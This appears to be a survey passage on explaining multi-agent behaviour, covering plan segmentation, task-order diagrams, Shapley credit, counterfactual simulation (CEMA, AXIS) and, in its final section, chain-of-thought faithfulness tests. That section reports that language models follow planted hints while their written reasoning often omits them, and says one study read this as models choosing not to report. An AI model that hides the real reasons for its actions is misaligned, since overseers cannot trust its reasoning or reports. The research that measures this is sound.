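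However, the tree and the network can choose the same action based on different inputs. If the network is reacting to the warning lamp, it will wait whenever the tree does, and comparing their actions won't reveal the problem. Switching off the lamp while the corridor is occupied would reveal it, but somebody has to think of trying that. If the tree controls the robot, the engineer can read which inputs the tree tests. If the lamp isn't among them, a broken bulb won't change what the robot does.

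## How can the joint behaviour of a team be summarised?

Training the robots' decision trees jointly can preserve the team's coordination, but reading the trees one at a time does not show how the robots coordinate. Suppose both robots at the corridor run learned policies and an engineer records 100 encounters.

| What happens | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits and robot 2 crosses at once | 40 |
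| Robot 1 crosses at once and robot 2 waits | 30 |
| Robot 1 crosses at once and robot 2 takes the detour | 30 |

A program that summarises each robot separately will report that robot 1 usually crosses at once (60 encounters) and that robot 2 most often does the same (40, against 30 for each alternative). Both summaries are accurate, but together they suggest a collision that never happens. Boggess and colleagues warn that each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely joint behaviour.

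Separate summaries also leave out who worked together, which tasks had to come first and how much the order varies. Schneider and colleagues similarly argue that explanations for planned teams have to combine the allocation of tasks, the schedule and the routes, because giving a task to a different robot changes the schedule, which changes the routes.

### Cutting a plan into pictures

A supervisor who has to approve a plan for many robots will want to check that none of them collide. This is hard to do on a single map of all the routes, because two lines can cross even if the robots pass that point minutes apart. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *MAPS-X*, cut the plan into periods and draw one picture for each, so that no two routes touch within a picture. For a finished plan, a simple procedure finds the smallest number of pictures:

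1. Start a picture at the beginning of the plan and extend it one time step at a time.
2. When a robot reaches a place that another robot visits in the same picture, end the picture just before that step and start a new one.
3. Repeat until the plan ends.

The procedure works because ending a picture early never helps. It only leaves more of the plan for later pictures.

In the corridor, the plan with the lowest team cost needs two pictures. One shows robot 2 crossing while robot 1 stands at the entrance, and the other shows robot 1 crossing. If robot 1 takes the detour instead, one picture is enough, provided the robots park in separate bays at each end. This plan is the easiest to check, but it raises the team cost from 16 to 17.

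A planner can look for plans that need few pictures, but this is much harder than dividing a finished plan into pictures. For a fixed number of robots, an algorithm can find a collision-free plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the map, but finding one that needs at most a given number of pictures is NP-hard even for two robots.

Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, adapted a standard algorithm to this problem. The standard version plans each robot's route separately and looks for collisions. When it finds one, it forbids one of the two robots from being in that place at that time and replans that robot's route. The adapted version also replans when a plan needs too many pictures. It finds a place where two routes meet within what would otherwise be one picture, and forbids one of the two robots from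 visiting that place at the planned time.

The most scalable variant plans each robot's route around every place that the other robots visit during the same picture. It can miss plans that exist, but it worked well in tests. With 30 robots on a 33×33 grid, it reduced the number of pictures from about 24 to 6 and took a similar computing time to the standard algorithm, but the robots' routes became longer.

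Kottinger and colleagues argue that people can check these pictures easily because the brain detects crossing lines at an early stage of visual processing. Their experiments measured computing time, number of pictures and route length, so they don't show whether supervisors catch more errors with the pictures. The pictures also show only that the plan is safe if every robot keeps to its schedule. If robot 2 stalls in the corridor, the second picture will still show a clear route for robot 1.

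### Putting the team's tasks in order

Segmentation requires a complete plan with a shared clock. Robots that run their own learned policies may have neither, but each one can record its own observations, actions and rewards. A program can extract the tasks each robot completed from these records, in the order that robot completed them. Boggess and colleagues combine these lists into a diagram that shows which tasks came before which:

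1. Create a node for each task and label it with the robots that completed it. If several robots completed a task together, they share a node.
2. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one on the same robot's list.
3. Remove any arrow that a longer chain of arrows makes redundant.

Suppose robot 1 brings a ramp (A), robot 2 brings a crate (B), and then they load the crate together (C). Robot 1's list is A, C and robot 2's list is B, C. Combining the lists gives the diagram A → C ← B. Both A and B come before C, but neither list shows whether A comes before B. This is a partial order, meaning that it fixes the order of some pairs of tasks but not others.

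The diagrams from many simulated episodes can then answer three types of question. These are the answers for the ramp and the crate:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do the robots do C? | A and B must be completed first. |
| Why don't the robots do C when only A is completed? | B must be completed. |
| What do the robots do after A? | They do C. They may also do B. |

For "when" and "why not" questions, the program looks for a short logical formula, as in Hayes and Shah's method. The program uses "must" for conditions with a known place in the order and "may" for the others. The algorithm doesn't depend on how the robots learned their policies, but someone with domain knowledge has to choose the conditions relevant to each task.

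The word "may" is easy to misread. Robot 2 may bring the crate after robot 1 brings the ramp, but only because the records leave the order open; bringing the crate doesn't depend on the ramp. An operator who reads "B may need to be completed" as a requirement could delay robot 1 unnecessarily.

The diagram can leave out an order that always holds. Suppose robot 1 always waits for robot 2 to cross the corridor first. The two crossings are separate tasks on separate lists, and no shared task connects them, so the diagram leaves them unordered. The program will report that robot 1 "may" cross after robot 2, although it always does. A log with synchronised clocks would show the true order, but the method doesn't require one.

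Something similar seems to have happened in the largest warehouse test, where four robots completed 19 tasks. The program's answers to "when" questions contained 153 conditions, all of them "may" conditions. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to how independently the robots worked. The diagrams averaged 20 nodes, including one for the start, and 19 arrows, so no task had arrows from two others. This suggests that no shared tasks connected the robots' separate lists. An answer with 153 possibilities would be useless to an operator, even if it were accurate.

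*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) describes a method that lets users propose a whole plan for the team. If the robots can't carry it out, the method explains why, for instance because one task has to come before another. In the user study, participants then judged whether a third plan was feasible, which tests whether they can apply the explanation to a new case.

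### How much the diagrams cover, and whether they help

Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram is correct (no path through it contradicts the order in which any robot did its tasks) and complete (each robot's full task list appears along some path). But the proof covers a single episode, not the policies that produced it. If the robots behave differently in 1% of episodes, a sample of 100 episodes has about a 37% chance of including none of those.

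In a search-and-rescue task with nine robots and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes, while a baseline that drew a separate graph for each robot had 534. However, the baseline's graphs covered 100 episodes and each diagram covered only one. All 100 diagrams were different, so showing them all would take about 800 nodes. The figure of 8 fairly describes what users see only if a few diagrams can represent the rest.

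In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it and which tasks had to come first. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. Their ratings of the two hardly differed, and the new summaries scored significantly higher only for completeness.

For each of the three most common plans, participants in the study saw a table of robots and tasks and a list of rules about the order of the tasks, rather than the diagrams themselves. The baseline showed flowcharts, so some of the improvement may have come from replacing a picture with a table.

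In the second study, 21 people used the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict what the robots would do. They did much better with the new answers than with the baseline for all three types (standardised effects of 2.2 to 3.0), and rated the new answers higher on all seven measures. The extra "may" conditions didn't slow them down. But the baseline answers never included "may", while some test questions were about which tasks could happen next or had "maybe" as an answer option. People with the baseline had little chance of getting those right, so the study probably overstates how much the new method would improve on an explanation that expressed uncertainty in some other way.

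### Sharing out the credit

An operator may also want to know how much each robot contributes, for instance to decide whether the team could manage with fewer robots. Suppose robot 1 alone delivers 4 parcels an hour, robot 2 alone delivers 6, and together they deliver 14. The team delivers 4 more than the two would separately, and we can't tell from either robot's individual record how to divide the credit for those 4.

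The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, is a standard way to divide credit among the robots. Each robot's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the robots could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Robot 1 adds | Robot 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, then robot 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Robot 2, then robot 1 | 8 | 6 |
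| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 8 |

The shares add up to 14, and each robot gets half of the 4 extra parcels. For a set N of n agents, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i, and v(S) is what that group achieves by itself. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i.

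Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, applied Shapley values to teams trained by reinforcement learning. In one game, six agents harvested apples. Five had similar Shapley values, while the sixth had a value near zero. Recordings showed the sixth agent wandering around without harvesting anything. When they removed it completely, the team's reward stayed at about 450. The Shapley value had correctly predicted the effect of removing the agent, which is a change a developer might actually make.

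The main difficulty is that a team of n agents has 2ⁿ possible groups, which is 4 for two agents and 1,048,576 for 20. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing exact Shapley values for a single time step took about two hours with 20 agents.

Heuillet and colleagues reduced the work by sampling groups at random and running each one with and without the agent being assessed. In a game where three equally fast predators chased a prey, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. Sampling is still slow. With 1,000 samples per agent, the calculation for five apple harvesters took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

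### What it means to remove an agent

The Shapley value formula requires the team's result without a given agent, but most simulators can't remove an agent partway through a run, so researchers have to choose how the "absent" agent behaves. Heuillet and colleagues compared three options: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying another agent's actions. In the apple game, doing nothing and copying gave Shapley values that differed by 73 units of reward on average, which is large given that the whole team earned about 450. Copying and acting at random differed by only 20.5 units. They recommend doing nothing, because an agent that copies or acts at random can cause damage, such as harvesting every apple from a tree so that it never grows more.

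The choice of replacement action can completely change the result for a single decision. When robot 1 waits at the corridor, replacing its action with "do nothing" makes no difference, so the wait has an importance of zero. If robot 1 acts at random instead, it may drive into the corridor and block robot 2, so the same wait looks very important. The first test measures whether the team needs robot 1 to act, and the second measures whether the team needs it to behave sensibly. Mahjoub and colleagues note that an idle robot can also get in the way. If robot 1 stopped inside the corridor, it would hold up robot 2, whereas an absent robot would not.

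Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found a similar dependence in teams of language-model agents. When they removed agents from teams that had a coordinator, most of the credit went to a few agents, because those teams couldn't work without the coordinator. When they kept every role but gave an agent a different language model, the credit was more evenly spread. They also tested a shortcut in which a language model predicts how the team would do without an agent. In a planning task in Minecraft, its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed.

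An agent can help its team on one measure and hurt it on another, so its credit also depends on which result is measured. In a team of medical agents, Lu and colleagues replaced the language model used by the "Specialist". The team's diagnoses became slightly less accurate, but its answers about medical ethics improved more than when any other agent got the new model.

The agent that does the most visible work does not always have the highest Shapley value. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents propose strategies, vote on them and assign the task to one agent. When the system ran without a memory of earlier tasks, the largest agent always had the highest Shapley value, even where other agents were chosen more often, because it also helped to judge the proposals.

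### Cheaper measures of importance

The simplest alternative to the Shapley value is to remove one agent from the full team and measure the loss. In the parcel example, removing robot 1 reduces deliveries by 8 parcels and removing robot 2 reduces them by 10. The ranking is the same as before, but the numbers add up to 18, more than the team delivers, so they can't serve as shares of the total.

Lu and colleagues found that this method usually ranked agents similarly to the Shapley value (average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of change) while using 2.2 to 11.9 times less computation. It did badly when two agents had the same role. Suppose either of two robots could deliver 10 parcels, and both together still deliver 10. Removing either one alone doesn't reduce deliveries, so both score zero, and an operator who removed both because of these scores would have no deliveries.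 Their Shapley values are 5 each, which avoids that mistake but doesn't show that the team could do without one of them.

Mahjoub and colleagues apply the same idea at every time step. Their program copies the simulation once for each agent, makes that agent do nothing for one step, and records the difference in the team's reward. The agent's importance is the average of these differences:

importanceᵢ = (1/T) Σ (rᵗ − rᵗ₋ᵢ),

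where T is the number of steps, rᵗ is the team's reward at step t, and rᵗ₋ᵢ is the reward when agent i does nothing. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of doubling with each one. The results correlated strongly with exact Shapley values in two games with four agents, one about gathering food and the other about moving shelves in a warehouse.

However, each comparison covers only one step, so it misses delayed effects. If the team gets its reward when a parcel arrives, the comparison credits the robot that delivers it but not a robot that stood aside four minutes earlier.

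*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) accounts for delayed effects by training a "masking" agent for each member of the team. At each step, the masking agents decide whose actions to replace with random ones. Training rewards them for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its original level. They learn not to replace an agent's actions when doing so would lower the team's reward, so a low probability of replacement indicates an important agent. The method needs a simulator for training, but no access to the team's internal workings.

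This measure changes from moment to moment, whereas a Shapley value averages over many episodes and can't explain an individual episode. In a simulated football attack, the measure picked out the player with the ball, then the one running to receive a pass, and finally the one who scored.

To test fidelity, Chen and colleagues randomised the actions of the agent that each method rated most important and measured how much the team's reward changed. Their method scored 11% to 118% higher than three alternatives across seven tasks, but this test favours it because its training used the same kind of randomisation. A more convincing test replaced the actions of the agent rated most important with ones that had worked in similar situations in successful episodes. With their method, the average reward rose in all seven tasks, and by more than with any of the alternatives.

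Thirty-six people also watched recordings with the important agents marked. 75% thought the new method's choices matched human intuition better, and 58% found it helpful for identifying flaws in the team's strategy. Matching intuition is a weak test because the method should sometimes surprise people. For example, in a simulated battle where 27 units beat 30, the method picked out units on the flanks that were spreading out to surround the enemy. Someone watching only the units that were firing or being hit could easily have missed them.

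## How can one agent's decision be traced to what others did?

A Shapley value might show that robot 1 adds 6 parcels an hour to the team's output, but it doesn't explain why the robot stopped at the corridor this morning. Other measures of credit for team success, such as Chen and colleagues' masking agents or the causal scores in Weinberg (2025), *MACIE*, also don't explain individual decisions. Explaining a decision requires finding which of the other agents' actions it depended on. One way is to go back to a point before the decision and simulate what else could have happened.

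### Simulating alternative worlds

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method of this kind called CEMA. It has three steps:

1. A program rolls the situation back to a time before the agent made the decision.
2. It simulates many ways that events could have continued from there. For each of these simulated worlds, it records what the other agents did, what rewards the agent earned and whether the agent made the same decision.
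3. It ranks possible causes by how strongly they go with the decision across the worlds.

The ranking follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas, which holds that people pick out causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which events tend to occur with the outcome.

Suppose the program simulates 100 worlds for the corridor.

| | Robot 1 waits | Robot 1 doesn't wait | Total |
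|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 approaches | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Robot 2 stays away | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Robot 1 waits in 90% of the worlds where robot 2 approaches and in 10% of the other worlds, a difference of 0.8. If robot 1 waited equally often whether or not robot 3 was charging nearby, the difference for robot 3 would be zero, and the explanation would omit robot 3.

CEMA fits a logistic regression because many things vary at once. The regression predicts the decision from all the recorded features and gives each one a weight. The features are yes-or-no statements about the other agents, such as whether a vehicle stops or is slower than the car. Many are based on averages over time, so a vehicle that speeds up and then brakes could appear to keep a constant speed. To avoid this, CEMA calculates the features separately for the time before the decision and from the decision onwards.

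### Purpose and mechanism

CEMA uses these weights to explain a decision by its mechanism, meaning what the other agents did. It also explains the decision by its purpose, meaning what the agent gained. For each type of reward, CEMA subtracts the average in the worlds without the decision from the average in the worlds with it, and reports the largest differences. A self-driving car's reward types include time to its destination, collisions and sharp acceleration.

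In one test, a self-driving car changed lanes after another vehicle cut in front of it and slowed down. CEMA first explained the lane change by its purpose, which was to shorten the journey. When asked why changing lanes would do that, its explanation was mechanistic: the other vehicle would be slower. When asked why again, it explained that the other vehicle was going to brake and turn right.

The calculation for purpose can go badly wrong if the program rolls back too far. Suppose robot 1 arrives at minute 8 whenever it waits. Of the 42 worlds where it doesn't wait, it takes the detour in 6 and arrives at minute 9, and it crosses an empty corridor in 36 and arrives at minute 4. The average arrival time is then 8 minutes with waiting and about 4.7 without, so waiting appears to delay robot 1 by more than three minutes. This comparison is misleading because robot 1 mostly waits when robot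 2 is coming, and when robot 2 is coming, waiting gets robot 1 across a minute sooner than the detour.

Gyevnar and colleagues reduce this problem by using two starting points. To explain a decision by its purpose, they roll back to just before the decision, when robot 2 would already be on its way. To explain it by its mechanism, they roll back to before the agent's previous action, so that the other agents' behaviour has time to vary. They compare the purpose calculation to measuring a treatment's effect in a randomised trial, but the agent's decision isn't randomised. Anything that still varies after the starting point, such as whether robot 2 turns back, can therefore distort the result if it affects both the decision and the reward.

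### Tests on simulated roads

The researchers tested CEMA on a planner for self-driving cars in four scenarios: the lane change, a turn at a junction, a roundabout and merging into a queue. The program simulated 100 worlds for each question. Its answers agreed with explanations from the planner's developers, two of whom also worked on CEMA.

The main causes stayed at the top of the ranking when the researchers put up to 20 vehicles on the road. With 20 vehicles, the lane-change scenario had 180 features. When there are more features than simulated worlds, many different sets of weights can fit the data about equally well, so the lower-ranked causes are less certain.

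The ranking also changed little when the researchers made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour less accurate, even when they were almost uniform guesses. The corridor example shows why this is plausible. If robot 2 approached in only 20 worlds, and robot 1 waited in 18 of them, the proportion would still be 90%. But the experiment tests only the effect of errors in how often the simulator produces each behaviour. If the simulator misrepresented how robot 1 responds to robot 2, the explanation would be wrong.

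In a user study, 54 people watched videos of driving scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. The researchers selected 25 of the best explanations for each of the four scenarios, and another 200 people rated a mixture of these and CEMA's. CEMA's explanations got significantly higher ratings when participants didn't know which were CEMA's, but the difference wasn't significant when bold type identified them. Participants thus rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as good ones from lay people.

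However, the researchers didn't tell the raters where the car was going, to avoid biasing them. The raters therefore couldn't directly check a claim that a manoeuvre got the car to its destination sooner, and could judge only whether the claim sounded reasonable.

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied a larger set of these human explanations, with 382 raters and 14 scenarios. The best predictor of high quality and trust ratings was how much the rater thought the explanation mentioned the car's goals or intentions. Raters gave slightly lower quality ratings to explanations that described how the scenario could have been different. This suggests that people will be more satisfied with "Waiting gets me there sooner than the detour" than with "If robot 2 had stayed away, I would have crossed." It isn't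 an objection to CEMA, which uses alternative worlds to find reasons but mostly reports the reasons themselves.

### Was the extra trust deserved?

In the CEMA study, half of the 200 raters answered questions about trust before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was significantly higher in the second group, but only by 0.11 on a five-point scale. The second group's average rating for "The decisions of self-driving cars are predictable" was 3.33, compared with 3.10 in the first group. Agreement that self-driving cars are reliable hardly differed (2.32 and 2.30). Everyone in the second group had seen both CEMA's explanations and human ones, so the study can't show that CEMA's caused the increase.

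Trust is deserved if people trust a system more when it is reliable and less when it isn't. The study couldn't test this, because the car's manoeuvre succeeded in all four scenarios. Also, the questions were about self-driving cars in general, and a few good explanations from one simulated planner are a poor reason to trust all self-driving cars.

One of CEMA's answers shows how an explanation could create too much trust. At the junction, the car turned right without stopping because another vehicle had stopped, apparently to turn left. The simulated passenger asked whether this could have caused a collision, and CEMA answered, "A collision would not have occurred." Even with a perfect simulator, 100 worlds without a collision wouldn't justify that certainty, because a sample of that size can miss rare events. The researchers' later work includes a version of this junction where the other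 vehicle speeds up again, goes straight on and collides with the turning car.

A better study would mix safe and unsafe manoeuvres and measure whether the explanations helped people tell them apart.

### Letting a language model choose what to simulate

That later work, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), presents AXIS. In AXIS, a language model selects a few specific changes to simulate instead of relying on a large random sample. The model can send four kinds of query to the simulator.

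| Query | What the simulator does | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Runs the situation without one agent | Without robot 2, robot 1 crosses at once. |
| What if | Makes an agent take a chosen action | If robot 2 takes the detour, robot 1 crosses at once. |
| Add | Puts in another agent with its own destination | If another robot crosses straight after robot 2, robot 1 takes the detour. |
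| What | Looks up what an agent was doing at a given time | At minute 2, robot 2 was in the corridor. |

The language model starts with a text description of the situation and the user's question. In each round, it sends a query, receives the result as text and writes a provisional explanation. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if it has enough information, and then writes a final explanation from everything it has gathered.

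The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, which had up to five vehicles each and 22 questions in total. In two scenarios another driver behaved irrationally, and in three the car couldn't see one of the vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated on five-point scales how good the explanations seemed and how well they matched the researchers' own. It also used them to predict the car's goal and its next action, each from four options. In the table, the first number is for the language model alone and the second for the same model with AXIS.

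| Model | Preference | Correctness | Goal predicted | Action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

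Correctness rose for all five models, but preference fell for three. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the judge often gave low preference scores because explanations left out details such as exact times and distances, which people might not want.

AXIS helped the judge predict the goal better for four models, but the next action for only two. Without any explanation, the judge got 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions right. Llama's own explanations had therefore made the judge's action predictions much worse, and much of the large improvement came from undoing that harm. The sample is also small, since the increase from 59% to 73% for GPT-4.1 amounts to three more questions out of 22.

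The comparison gives AXIS an advantage because the researchers scored its best explanation from any round, chosen by preference and correctness ratings, while the language model alone had only one attempt. AXIS ran for about five rounds on average, so some of the increase in correctness may come from picking the best of several attempts. A user couldn't pick this way without already having a correct explanation to compare with.

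The simulations do seem to matter, though. DeepSeek-V3 used the "remove" and "what if" queries less than most of the models and had the lowest correctness score with AXIS. But a model can still use the right results badly. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it hadn't tested before and then based its explanation on that result alone. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study had no human participants, so we don't yet know whether AXIS helps people.

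### Correlation and removal

CEMA looks for features that correlate with the decision, while a "remove" query changes one thing and reruns the situation, so the two methods can give different answers. Suppose robot 3 nearly always follows robot 2 towards the corridor, but robot 1 reacts only to robot 2. Robot 3's approach will correlate with robot 1's waiting almost as strongly as robot 2's does. CEMA's regression can separate their effects only if enough of the simulated worlds contain one robot's approach without the other's. If robot 3 is removed, robot 1 still waits, which shows that robot 1 wasn't reacting to robot 3.

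As with Debrief, removing one factor at a time would miss both causes if robots 2 and 3 were both approaching and either was enough to make robot 1 wait. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, address this problem with two definitions:

- **Sufficient explanation.** A smallest set of elements that still produces the outcome when everything else is gone. Here, robot 2 is one such set and robot 3 is another.
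- **Necessary explanation.** A smallest set of elements whose removal changes the outcome. Here, it contains both robots.

"Smallest" means no element can be left out. A sufficient explanation helps reproduce a failure, and a necessary one helps prevent it. An element's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, so robots 2 and 3 each have a responsibility of ½.

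They applied these definitions to crashes by simulated cars with neural network controllers, on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. Their program first removes random sets of obstacles to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash, then uses the estimates to guide its search for an explanation. With 19 obstacles, there are 262,144 possible sets to remove, because the obstacle that the car hit has to stay. On every track, the guided search needed fewer simulations than trying sets in order of size, but its average still ranged from 52 to 2,305 simulations per explanation. Running that many may be acceptable for an engineer investigating a crash, but probably not for an operator waiting at the corridor.

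The definition of a necessary explanation is also weaker than the name suggests. It requires only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so removing two obstacles would count even if the car then crashed into a third.

### When the other agents react

Unlike obstacles, agents may change their behaviour when one of them is removed. If robot 2 disappears, robot 3 may set off earlier, and robot 1 may wait for robot 3 instead. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates such reactions from an action's other effects. Its method traces an action forwards to its outcome, whereas CEMA traces a decision back to what other agents did.

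One of their examples is a simulated hospital patient with sepsis. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician can overrule it. The treatment failed, but the researchers estimated an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10. They divided this effect by comparing three cases:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions by the AI and clinician | Chance of success |
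|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0% |
| Original | Those they would have made after the alternative | About 37% |
| Alternative | Those they would have made after the alternative | 82% |

The first increase, about 46% of the total effect, comes from how the AI and the clinician would have responded. The rest comes from the treatment's effect on the patient's condition. The researchers suggest using this division to assign blame more fairly, because a clinician might be expected to foresee how a patient will respond but not what an unfamiliar AI system will recommend next. On that basis, the clinician would get 73.5% of the blame for their action.

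These figures depend on an assumption about chance. Suppose robot 2 stalls in the corridor after robot 1 lets it go first. A worn motor might have stalled it even if it had gone second, but a box left in the corridor for a minute probably wouldn't have. Both causes can fit the same records, so no one can tell from the records alone what would have happened that day. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore restrict how chance can affect events in their model, and acknowledge that such assumptions are often false in practice. CEMA doesn't face this problem in the same form, because it samples new chance events in every world. Its explanations therefore describe how robot 1 tends to behave in such situations, which may differ from what would have happened that day.

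### Without a simulator

CEMA needs a model that can predict how the whole situation might continue, including how the agent itself would respond. AXIS needs a simulator that can run the agents' policies and override their actions. For each new environment, someone also has to choose the features for CEMA or decide how to describe the simulation in text for AXIS. The researchers have tested both methods only on driving.

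A warehouse that leases its robots may not be able to run such simulations. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) proposes using knowledge of similar agents instead. In its example, some agents prefer red pills and others green. After an agent picks up a red pill with the left-hand door open, a model of the agent population gives a 99.6% probability that it prefers red. The model can then predict what the same agent would have done if the other door had been open.

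An operator could similarly use records from other robots of the same type to estimate whether robot 1 would have waited without robot 2. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely those robots resembled robot 1, and if robot 1 were the first of its kind, there would be no such records.

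## Does a language-model agent's written reasoning explain what it did?

Warehouse operators who can't simulate their robots may still have written reasoning to read if language models control the robots. A language-model agent gets its instructions and observations in a prompt and typically writes out some reasoning before it acts. The language models in earlier sections mostly put a planner's findings into words or, in AXIS, chose what to simulate. Here the language model makes the decision itself, and its log already seems to contain the explanation.

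### What the agent leaves behind

Suppose a language model controls robot 1 and lets robot 2 cross first. Its log might contain five kinds of record.

| Record | Example | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | "Robot 2's parcel is urgent, so I should wait." | Anything the model writes afterwards, including the command to wait |
| Plan | "Wait, cross, then report." | Later steps, if the model follows it |
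| Tool call | A command to stop for 4 minutes | The robot, whose software carries out the command |
| Message | "Go ahead, I'll wait." | Robot 2's next decision |
| Report | "I waited for the urgent parcel." | Later decisions, but not the wait it describes |

Like the generated rationales for Frogger moves, an agent's report may give a reason that played no part in its action, but the report can still affect later actions if it stays in the prompt. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) describes an agent's reasoning as a persistent belief state that guides its later decisions. If robot 1 wrongly reports that it waited for an urgent parcel, it may wait next time because of that report.

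A language-model agent's written reasoning is transparent only to the extent that its action depends on it, and reading the text doesn't reveal how much it does. The reasoning looks transparent because it comes before the action, but the model has no rule like a BDI agent's plan conditions to tie the action to what it wrote. It generates the command from its training and everything in its prompt, and the reasoning is only part of that input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes robot actions generated through the written reasoning from actions generated alongside it. If robot 1 would have waited whatever it had written, its reasoning is a post-hoc explanation, even though it came before the action.

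### Adding a hint

One test looks for influences that the reasoning leaves out:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In the corridor example, an engineer could add "The shift manager expects robot 1 to take the detour" to the instructions. If the robot takes the detour only when this sentence is present, but its reasoning mentions only congestion, the reasoning omits the sentence that changed its decision.

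*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues, such as a supposed expert's answer, to difficult reasoning questions. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

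Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 69.7% of the time on average, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of how often it acknowledged hints. The models acknowledged hints from a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

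These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier score. Young suggests the score was higher because the hints were more explicit, the criteria were broader and the model may have been updated. In the same study, for hints that quoted a Stanford professor's opinion, counting any mention of the professor gave a score of 97.3%, while a language model that judged whether the answer depended on the opinion gave the same text 53.9%. Much of the reasoning apparently mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as the reason for the answer.

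Users often see only the final answer, which is a worse guide than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the 12 models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a model followed a hint, the hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. An operator who reads only robot 1's closing report could therefore miss a reason that is in the log. Some companies also show only a summary of their models' reasoning, so outsiders can't run the test on the original text.

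In Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), 11 models tested in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This is much lower than Young's figures but can't be compared with them, because it covers every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it.

Mehta's models said yes 99.4% of the time when asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed it when asked. When told to report any hints before answering, the models also reported one in 68.2% of questions that had none. Asking robot 1 "Did the manager's note influence you?" is therefore a poor substitute for removing the note and running the robot again.

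The hint test also provides little evidence about influences that nobody planted. A model may acknowledge a hint more often when there is reason to distrust it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) showed that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary prompts without planted hints. A model may also arrive at the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

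### Cutting or editing the reasoning

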